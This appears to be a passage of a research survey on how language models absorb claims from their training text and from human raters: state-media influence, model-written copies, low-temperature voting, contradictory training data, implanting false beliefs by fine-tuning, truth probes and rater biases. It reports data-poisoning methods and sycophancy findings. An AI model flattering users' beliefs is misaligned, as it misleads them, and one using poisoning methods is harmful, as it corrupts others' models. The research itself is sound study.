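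*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough study of this route so far. It combines six studies, five of them about China.

They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. In the first study, they searched for these articles' wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set that draws on Common Crawl. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, that shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to count as a match. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

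When Waight and colleagues counted both state text and Chinese-language Wikipedia by wording, they found about 12 times as many documents matching state text as matching Wikipedia. They also give a ratio of about 41, but it counts Wikipedia by web address and so misses copies on other sites. Only 12% of the documents matching state text came from a known government or news site, and most shared passages with a state article rather than copying all of it. Much of the text had therefore reached the training set because other people had copied it, or because official phrases had become the standard way to write about politics.

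Companies might remove such text before training, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had probably seen the state text in training, though this doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

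#### The added-pretraining experiment

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that directly by giving copies of Llama 2 13b, an openly available model that had seen very little Chinese text, further pretraining on different Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers that matched the scripted articles in topic and date, and a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. All then received the same fine-tuning in English, and GPT-4o judged whether their answers to 144 questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra pretraining.

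After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time in Chinese. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was smaller in other languages. Among these, it was strongest in languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

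This part of the evidence is causal, because only the text about China's institutions differed between copies of the model. The institutions themselves were the same, so the change in the answers fails the counterfactual test. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that subject matter can't explain the whole effect. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because models are influenced most by the text they are trained on last, and here the state text came at the end of pretraining. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

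#### Comparing languages and countries

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the fourth study compared a model's answers in two languages. If Chinese state text influences a model, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

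When language models judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. The answer to the question in Chinese won more often, rising from 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the cause, because people who write in Chinese without government influence may also write more favorably about China than people who write in English. The added-pretraining experiment makes the state-media explanation more credible, but it used a small open model, so applying its result to a commercial model is still an inference.

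The sixth study was correlational and covered 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders and institutions, in both English and the local language. The less free a country's press was on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more the local-language answers favoured its rulers compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so.

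Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that might explain the pattern, including wealth and how much their citizens write online. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and it was specific to questions about the country itself, which counts against the idea that some languages produce friendlier answers in general. They argue that state control of the media best explains the six studies together, but acknowledge that no single study is decisive.

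#### Re-tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the audits and put the results on a companion website, *Model Audit*. It covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of them were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was fairly small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer won 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already praised the Chinese system. A difference between languages can therefore understate how far a model leans towards a government.

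One of the researchers, Solomon Messing, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much newer models favour a government in its own language. That is very strong, but it is based on country averages and has the same weaknesses as the original comparison. The researchers also changed their method to leave out questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the DeepSeek results are based on a more selective set of questions.

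Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state-media phrases from memory. Larger models do memorise more, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them longer replies, and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. The older models got neither the new instruction nor the extra length. The re-tests are therefore better evidence that the effect persists than that it has grown, and they have not been peer-reviewed.

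Official text can also be accurate. A smaller study by Waight and colleagues, of public health communication about vaccine schedules, suggested that other institutions can influence models in the same way. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that few other sources use. A health ministry publishing a correct vaccine schedule can meet these conditions as easily as a propaganda office. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence models this way, but expect some to try.

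### When models write the training text

People increasingly use models to restate claims, and that text can end up in later training data. Models make different errors from people when they do this. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model summaries of medical articles with human-written ones from NEJM Journal Watch. Taken together, the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more likely than the human-written ones to state a finding more broadly than the research supported. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the models it tested changed the source's sentiment in about 22% of summaries.

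Ghafouri and Ferrara measured which details are lost when a text is retold many times. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 trackable details, and had it retold in 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while survey figures, quotations and hedges soon disappeared. In a related study, texts that began with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence. People who read the final versions rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

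Few documents go through 100 models before a crawler finds them, so these figures describe an extreme case. But a later reader or model would need the lost hedges and sources to judge the claim. A cautious report that 215 X-rays showed no link between knuckle cracking and arthritis could become a flat statement that no link exists, with no mention of the X-rays.

Model-written copies also make it harder to tell how many people have checked a claim. Suppose that writers who look into a question independently get it right 80% of the time, and that you initially think the claim is as likely to be true as false. If three such writers assert it, the odds in its favour are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If one writer asserts it and a model produces two more versions of her article, the odds are still 4 to 1. In both cases, the training data contains three documents. Developers remove many duplicates, but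 they usually find them by looking for shared wording, as Waight and colleagues did when they searched for state text, so they can miss good paraphrases, which share little wording with the original.

Articles can also lack independence when the same model wrote them all. If the model believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a thousand users can each ask it for an article and publish the same error under their own names. Human writers copy each other too, but they read different things and sometimes consult a doctor.

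Successive models can then push a majority view further ahead. Suppose that 60% of human documents make the knuckle claim, and that each new model trains on a mixture of half human text and half text from the previous model. If q is the share of the mixture that makes the claim, and each model writes at a temperature of 0.5, the share for the next model is

q_next = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

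The last fraction is the earlier temperature formula for two possible answers. Starting from 60%, the share rises to 65%, then 68%, then 71%, and settles at 75%. At a temperature of 1, it would stay at 60% on average. The human half of the data stops the rise in this example. If each model trained only on its predecessor's text, the share would approach 100%, and the denials would disappear even with no new X-ray evidence. The real mixture of human and model text is hard to know because companies seldom publish what their training data contains.

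## What a model learns when its training texts contradict each other

The majority of a set of texts can be far more reliable than any one of them, provided that the writers made their mistakes independently. Suppose that 101 writers each investigate a yes-or-no question and each gets it right 60% of the time. The chance that most of them are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

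where k runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k writers are right. If 100 of the writers merely copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If the texts go back to five independent originals, each copied about equally often, the figure is 68%.

Pooling also makes things worse when most writers are wrong. If each writer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. This is less of a problem for questions with many possible answers, because the correct answer can be the most common one even when most writers are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 writers give an official's correct date of birth, and the other 80 are split evenly among 40 wrong dates. The correct date is still ten times as common as any other.

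A model that imitates these 100 writers perfectly and answers at a temperature of 1 gives the right date 20% of the time, as often as a writer picked at random. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time, because the other 80 writers' errors are scattered and no single wrong date is as common as the right one. The conformist bias that low temperatures add therefore makes the model more accurate than its sources here, although it makes the knuckle claim more frequent. Nearly everyone who thinks that knuckle cracking is harmful names arthritis, so their error is coherent, meaning that it follows a consistent rule or story, and it is common enough for low temperatures to amplify.

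### Models that outperform their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on game records from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the last up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a record, and nobody gave them the rules or told them which moves were good. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

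At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its likeliest move, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They had outplayed everyone they learned from. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, and a short proof explains why. If k players contribute equally to the data, the best predictor's move probabilities are the average of theirs. The expected quality R of its moves at a temperature of 1 is then

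R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

and an average cannot exceed the best player's R. Lowering the temperature replaces the average with something close to a vote. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder differently, the sound move is still the most common one in that position. The gains were indeed uneven. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

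The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Better players presumably share their remaining weaknesses, so a vote among them preserves those weaknesses. Moves in the 1500 data were also less varied, which fits this explanation. But the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up often, mostly openings and endgames, and three models are too few to establish the point. They add that their method only removes errors, and that it gives no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of a human expert.

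In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with written facts. They invented a world of people and places and simulated writers who each knew a random share of the facts and had a wrong belief about each of the others. Trained on text from 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 completed over 80% of them correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual writers.

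Real errors are seldom this scattered. Abreu and colleagues accept that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions, in which case voting fails. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. For two writers a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how good a writer's answer to a question is, g is the share of the texts on that question that the writer supplies, and E averages over questions. In plain terms, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it. Suppose that 90 of 100 people believe the knuckle claim and publish one text each, while the other ten are rheumatologists who publish 20 each. The training data then has 200 denials and 90 assertions, and the model follows the minority who know. In the researchers' simulation, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even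 when each writer knew 1% of the facts, given enough writers who kept closely to their own subjects. That condition probably holds for bridge engineering, which few amateurs write about, and fails for diets.

A model can also combine facts even when no single writer knew all of them. If one writer knows who an official's sister is and another knows where that woman works, a model trained on both writers' texts might work out where the official's sister works. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur together. The model answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

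### Scattered and coherent errors in mathematics

In these experiments, much of the improvement came from how the researchers got answers from the model. Training itself might also favour the truth, for example because correct solutions follow rules that are easier to learn than a list of mistakes. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on contradictory mathematics.

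The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the set the errors were random, while in the other every wrong answer to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A made-up example is differentiating x³ as 3x³, always leaving the exponent unchanged. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format in both versions.

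Researchers usually test such models by pairing the correct solution with one wrong solution and checking which the model finds more probable. This exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose that an error can take ten forms and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, and so wins every comparison without favouring the correct side at all. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

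share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Scattered errors, pairwise test | Scattered errors, corrected share | Coherent errors, corrected share | Coherent errors, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
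| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were scattered, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, a modest preference that the pairwise test overstated at 87.4%. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. They also spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low scores do not mean that they preferred falsehood. On a second training set, where problems recurred more often, a model with 12 million parameters already showed the preference, and it again reached 59% in a model with 86 million.

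When the errors were coherent, no model favoured the correct solutions. Scores fell just below 50% largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, models favoured the false one in 72% of pairs, and at four to one they did so in 90%. Comparing solutions in pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. When the errors were scattered, the correct solution kept 36% of the probability even alongside four different errors, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it.

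One coherent rule did not fit the pattern. It added the same constant to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The largest model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, but it means that consistency alone does not determine which errors persist.

Splitting errors among many wrong answers distorts the pairwise test, but it still helps someone who uses the model at a low temperature. When the models always produced their most likely text, the largest one solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors and 35.5% after training with errors that followed a coherent rule. The gap may exist partly because scattering makes each wrong answer less likely, as in the chess experiment, but the user gets more correct answers either way.

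#### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment varied how predictable the false answers were. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and always scored the correct solution against the same kind of pool, which had about 17 or 18 possible wrong solutions per problem. The experiment changed only how wrong solutions were chosen from the pool for the training data. When they were chosen at random, the models assigned the correct solution about 55 to 57% of the probability. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the wrong solution, through a table that the models could learn, the share fell to 43 to 45%. When the choice depended on a sum that the models never learned to use, the share rose to 53 to 56%.

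Whether an error is predictable therefore seems to matter more than the fact that it is wrong. However, in the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong solution in the training data, by about 65 to 35. The overall share may have fallen because the models' predictions about the arithmetic became less certain, with probability spread over other wrong solutions. Krestnikov had deleted the models' parameters and kept only ratios of probabilities, which can't distinguish between the two explanations. Increasing the model size didn't help much, since the preference against random errors was about the same at 3 billion parameters as at 418 million.

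#### The compression explanation

Krestnikov began with a different theory, that training favours rules that compress the text well. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. A correct rule compresses thousands of solutions into one pattern, while each random error needs its own entry. A coherent false rule compresses as well as the truth. But a more complicated false system takes more bits to store, so training should favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated.

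Two experiments that had seemed to confirm this no longer did so under the corrected measure. In the first, when the number of competing false rules rose from one to two, the truth's success in pairwise tests rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the second, a single false rule required storing between 1 and 64 constants. As the number of constants rose, the correct solution gained on the one wrong solution in the training data, but its share against all possible wrong solutions did not increase. In both cases the model had only become worse at predicting which error would come next. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on complexity, along with earlier claims that the effect appears at every size and that coherent errors beat the truth. Compression is still the motivation for the work, but it is not one of the findings.

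The withdrawals make the remaining results more credible, but these come from a single-author preprint on small models and artificial data. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave some support to the result on coherent errors. When half the paragraphs had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", the models showed no preference for the originals. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Their training data could give them an advantage, because a false rule about France would conflict with unaltered maps, train timetables and football results.

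### Learning which sources to absorb

A model could resist a coherent error if it had learned that the people who repeat it are unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach this. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings.

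In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on separate documents with questions and answers about the same strings. Each definition started with one of two tags, which were random strings with no prior meaning. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if xyz was Cleopatra in a reliable definition, xyz was a queen in the answers. In the second stage, the model was trained on new definitions with both tags, but no questions about the new strings, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was correct.

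When the researchers asked about the new strings, the model's answers were more in line with the definitions that had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well during training, but it used the unreliable ones less when it answered questions. This resembles success bias in human learning more than prestige bias, since the tag gained its influence by predicting other documents.

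The effect grew as the tag indicated reliability more consistently, and it disappeared when the tag was right only half the time. When the tag was right for 95% of people, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. So a source's good record could override direct evidence about a particular claim. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and the researchers reproduced it in other language models and, with an equivalent set-up, in an image classifier.

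The better supported of their two explanations concerns the small changes that training makes to the parameters. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction similar to the one for learning its questions and answers. The directions were less similar for the unreliable tag. Learning a reliable definition therefore also improved the answers. The researchers suspect that training on a few examples at a time encourages this similarity. Training on larger batches did weaken the effect, but it also made the model worse at everything, so the cause remains uncertain.

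The other explanation is that the model stores each definition together with its tag and later retrieves only the trusted ones. The simplest version of this idea seems less likely because a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could not identify which tag a string's definition had carried. Oddly, when the researchers asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it answered better if the definition had carried a completely new tag than if it had carried the reliable one. Perhaps the model had mostly learned to discount the unreliable source, but the researchers could not explain the result, and they call the lack of a conclusive explanation their main limitation.

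#### Reliability cues in real training text

Ordinary training documents carry no such tags. As *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out, models receive text from many sources with no record of its origin, so any distinctions they draw between sources must rest mainly on style. The persona hypothesis faces the same difficulty with real text. Developers could add labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it while training models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and the models learned faster. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents by source. Grouping may be enough, since random strings worked as tags for Krasheninnikov and colleagues. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025)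 found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short prompt.

The closest test at a larger scale gave little evidence that apparent credibility matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 model-written documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, invented but believable, or missing. The model adopted the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim clearly.

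This result is compatible with the earlier one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model evidence that only one of two sources predicted the answers. Slocum and colleagues changed names in documents that all supported the same claim, so no credible source in the new documents contradicted a less credible one. Their experiment shows that a famous name adds little to a claim that the other new documents repeat.

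It also shows that relatively few documents can overturn what a model learned in pretraining. The model usually began to adopt false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. It then used many of them in related tasks and defended them against a second model that argued for the truth. Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less stable. The model would use the false law to solve a physics problem but identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model's existing beliefs can therefore protect it against new coherent errors, but only weakly when the errors sound plausible. As in the state-media experiment, though, the new documents came last in training, and the same number scattered through pretraining might have less effect.

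### Truth directions

A model might internally mark which of several conflicting claims is true, even if it sometimes repeats the others. Researchers look for such a mark with a probe, a simple classifier that they fit to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for sentences labelled true or false:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h))

where h is the list of activations for one sentence, measured from the average over all sentences, and w is a list of weights. If one w separates true from false sentences on many subjects, researchers call it a truth direction.

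Probes often work well on simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer, or processing stage, of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from an early layer on. But when the researchers added "not" to the sentences, probes from those early layers got nearly all of them backwards. Probes handled both forms only from the middle layers on. The truth directions became unreliable when judging a sentence required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one.

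Such a direction can arise even when nothing in training rewards truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained very small models on sequences that each contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute. The attributes were either both the usual ones for their subjects or both random. A mismatch in the first pair therefore meant that the second attribute was random too, and a model could predict it better by giving the usual answer less probability. The models first memorised the usual attributes and then, much later in training, developed a direction that separated matching from mismatching pairs. Real text could have the same effect if false statements tend to appear together, as the persona hypothesis also assumes.

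In this experiment, a "true" attribute was the one that most often followed its subject. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth that larger models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". Truth directions may therefore mark what most texts say, which is the main objection to reading them as a sign that models track evidence. Tests on sentences about capitals and countries cannot settle this, because the true statements are also the ones most texts repeat. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that probes may detect what the model believes, which can differ from what is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that probes depend on the researchers' labels and classify claims as "true" or "false" even when the claims are contested or the model has never encountered them.

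The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted support the objection. Training on false documents did not change the facts, such as the 350 °F temperature for baking cakes, yet many of the implanted claims resembled genuine knowledge when the researchers probed the model. The probes could still distinguish claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A truth direction therefore seems to reflect how well a claim fits the rest of what the model has read. It can help expose an isolated falsehood, but a popular one, such as the knuckle claim, already fits the other texts.

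## What human raters reward when they compare answers

Raters can correct a falsehood that a model learned from its training text if they prefer the true answer to the popular one. But this only works if they can tell which answer is true, and they usually decide quickly, often on subjects they know little about.

### How choices become scores

The usual formula for fitting a reward model's scores to raters' choices, which depends only on the difference between two scores, is the Bradley-Terry model. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. It is easier to read if each answer has a strength s = e^r, where r is its score:

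P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An answer with twice the strength of its rival wins two comparisons out of three. Rearranging the formula gives the score gap that fits a given record of choices:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose two answers about knuckle cracking are equally accurate, clear and long, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time. A reward model that accurately predicts the raters' choices will score that answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

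The calculation uses only wins and losses, so a rater who picks an answer because it is accurate leaves the same record as one who picks it because it is flattering. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.20 more precise but doesn't separate these reasons. A 55–45 split could easily be luck after 100 comparisons and almost certainly isn't after 10,000. Reinforcement learning can then turn a gap this small into a larger change in what the assistant writes.

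### What raters see and what they have to check

A rater can see at once whether an answer is fluent, how long it is, how confident it sounds and whether it agrees with the user, but usually has to look something up to find out whether it is true. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the overall quality of a pair of answers. The median pay came to over £13 an hour, which works out at less than a minute and a half to read the request and both answers.

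Suppose a confident answer repeats the arthritis claim and a hedged one reports the X-ray studies. Raters who look the claim up always choose the hedged answer, and the others choose the confident one 60% of the time. If one rater in ten looks it up, the hedged answer wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the false, confident answer 0.16 higher. The hedged answer wins most comparisons only if more than one rater in six looks the claim up.

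In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and the second group agreed less about which texts contained them than about any other kind of error. Crowdworkers' general impression of a text also affected which errors they marked. When the researchers slipped in answers to different questions, crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, without good reason.

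Citations help show what raters check, because counting them is easier than reading the sources. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between assistants with web search. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations did so almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), raters penalised answers whose citations did not match their own reference lists, a fault that a reader can spot without opening a source. These raters preferred fewer citations overall, and they chose longer answers considerably more often.

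In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured many such traits at once. They took 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which answer showed more of each trait. They then measured how well the marks matched the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Users most strongly favored structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). They slightly disfavored answers that acknowledged uncertainty or limitations (−0.05). Users therefore seem to reward accuracy, or at least what Gemini marked as accurate. Because the traits overlap, these correlations don't show how much any one trait would matter on its own.

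A striking phrase can also attract a rater's attention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a rater comparing answers to a request for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rater preferred an answer with the remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" to one with suggestions of a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater's estimated gaze was concentrated on that remark.

### How confidence hides errors

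To test whether tone changes which errors raters notice, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the figures below.

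| Style instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, although the researchers found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so these percentages amount to about 14 and 6 wrong answers, a difference that chance could produce. Cautious answers were also shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers' figures come from many more answers, and the researchers found no evidence that assertive answers were more accurate. Complex language did not have the same effect, as crowdworkers found factual errors about equally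 often in simple and complex answers.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). That could partly be because good answers sound assertive, but answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest scores, which suggests that tone itself affects the scores. This is a problem for the knuckle question, because the evidence supports an answer that expresses slight doubt, and doubt makes an answer look less accurate.

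*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of disagreement among raters, warns that pairwise comparison favours assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and recommends adding other kinds of feedback, including absolute ratings. Absolute ratings may help only partly, because the scores that Hosking and his co-authors found to correlate with assertiveness were already absolute. Asking raters to look for specific errors may help more. In the same study, crowdworkers who had first looked for such errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely.

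### Expertise, fatigue and stress

The difference between what experts and non-experts reward can be small, even though experts should be harder to mislead. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues found that they all favoured much the same traits. On the same scale as before, the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The five traits on which the groups differed most were all matters of style, so any difference in how much they favoured factual correctness was no larger than the differences on those five.

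Expertise matters more in some fields. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts considered the reply dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to crowdworkers, because a single unusual judgement is enough to count against them, but it shows that a lay reader can see empathy in a reply that experts find dismissive.

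Raters' depth of expertise matters too. When an automated judge had disagreed with experts, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed them its reasons and asked them to reconsider. Experts in related subjects deferred to the judge significantly more often than those with deep expertise in the subject itself. The less specialized experts may have been less able to find faults in the judge's reasons, although the judge may sometimes have been right.

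The same rater may also judge differently under different conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress or distressing material changes which answers raters prefer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model would then learn an average over the raters' states. If rested raters choose the agreeable answer 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 60% of the time, and each group supplies half the labels, the average is 55% and the score gap is again 0.20. Collecting many labels would cancel out random lapses but not a shift in one direction. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who rank answers.

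*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides some direct evidence of fatigue in a simpler task, in which three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the late batches, and agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This suggests they were paying less attention, but a study of three people labelling sentiment is weak evidence about how raters compare answers.

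### Whether raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a formula like Bradley-Terry's to predict the choice from those features. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points, equivalent to a score gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the choice, and truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning.

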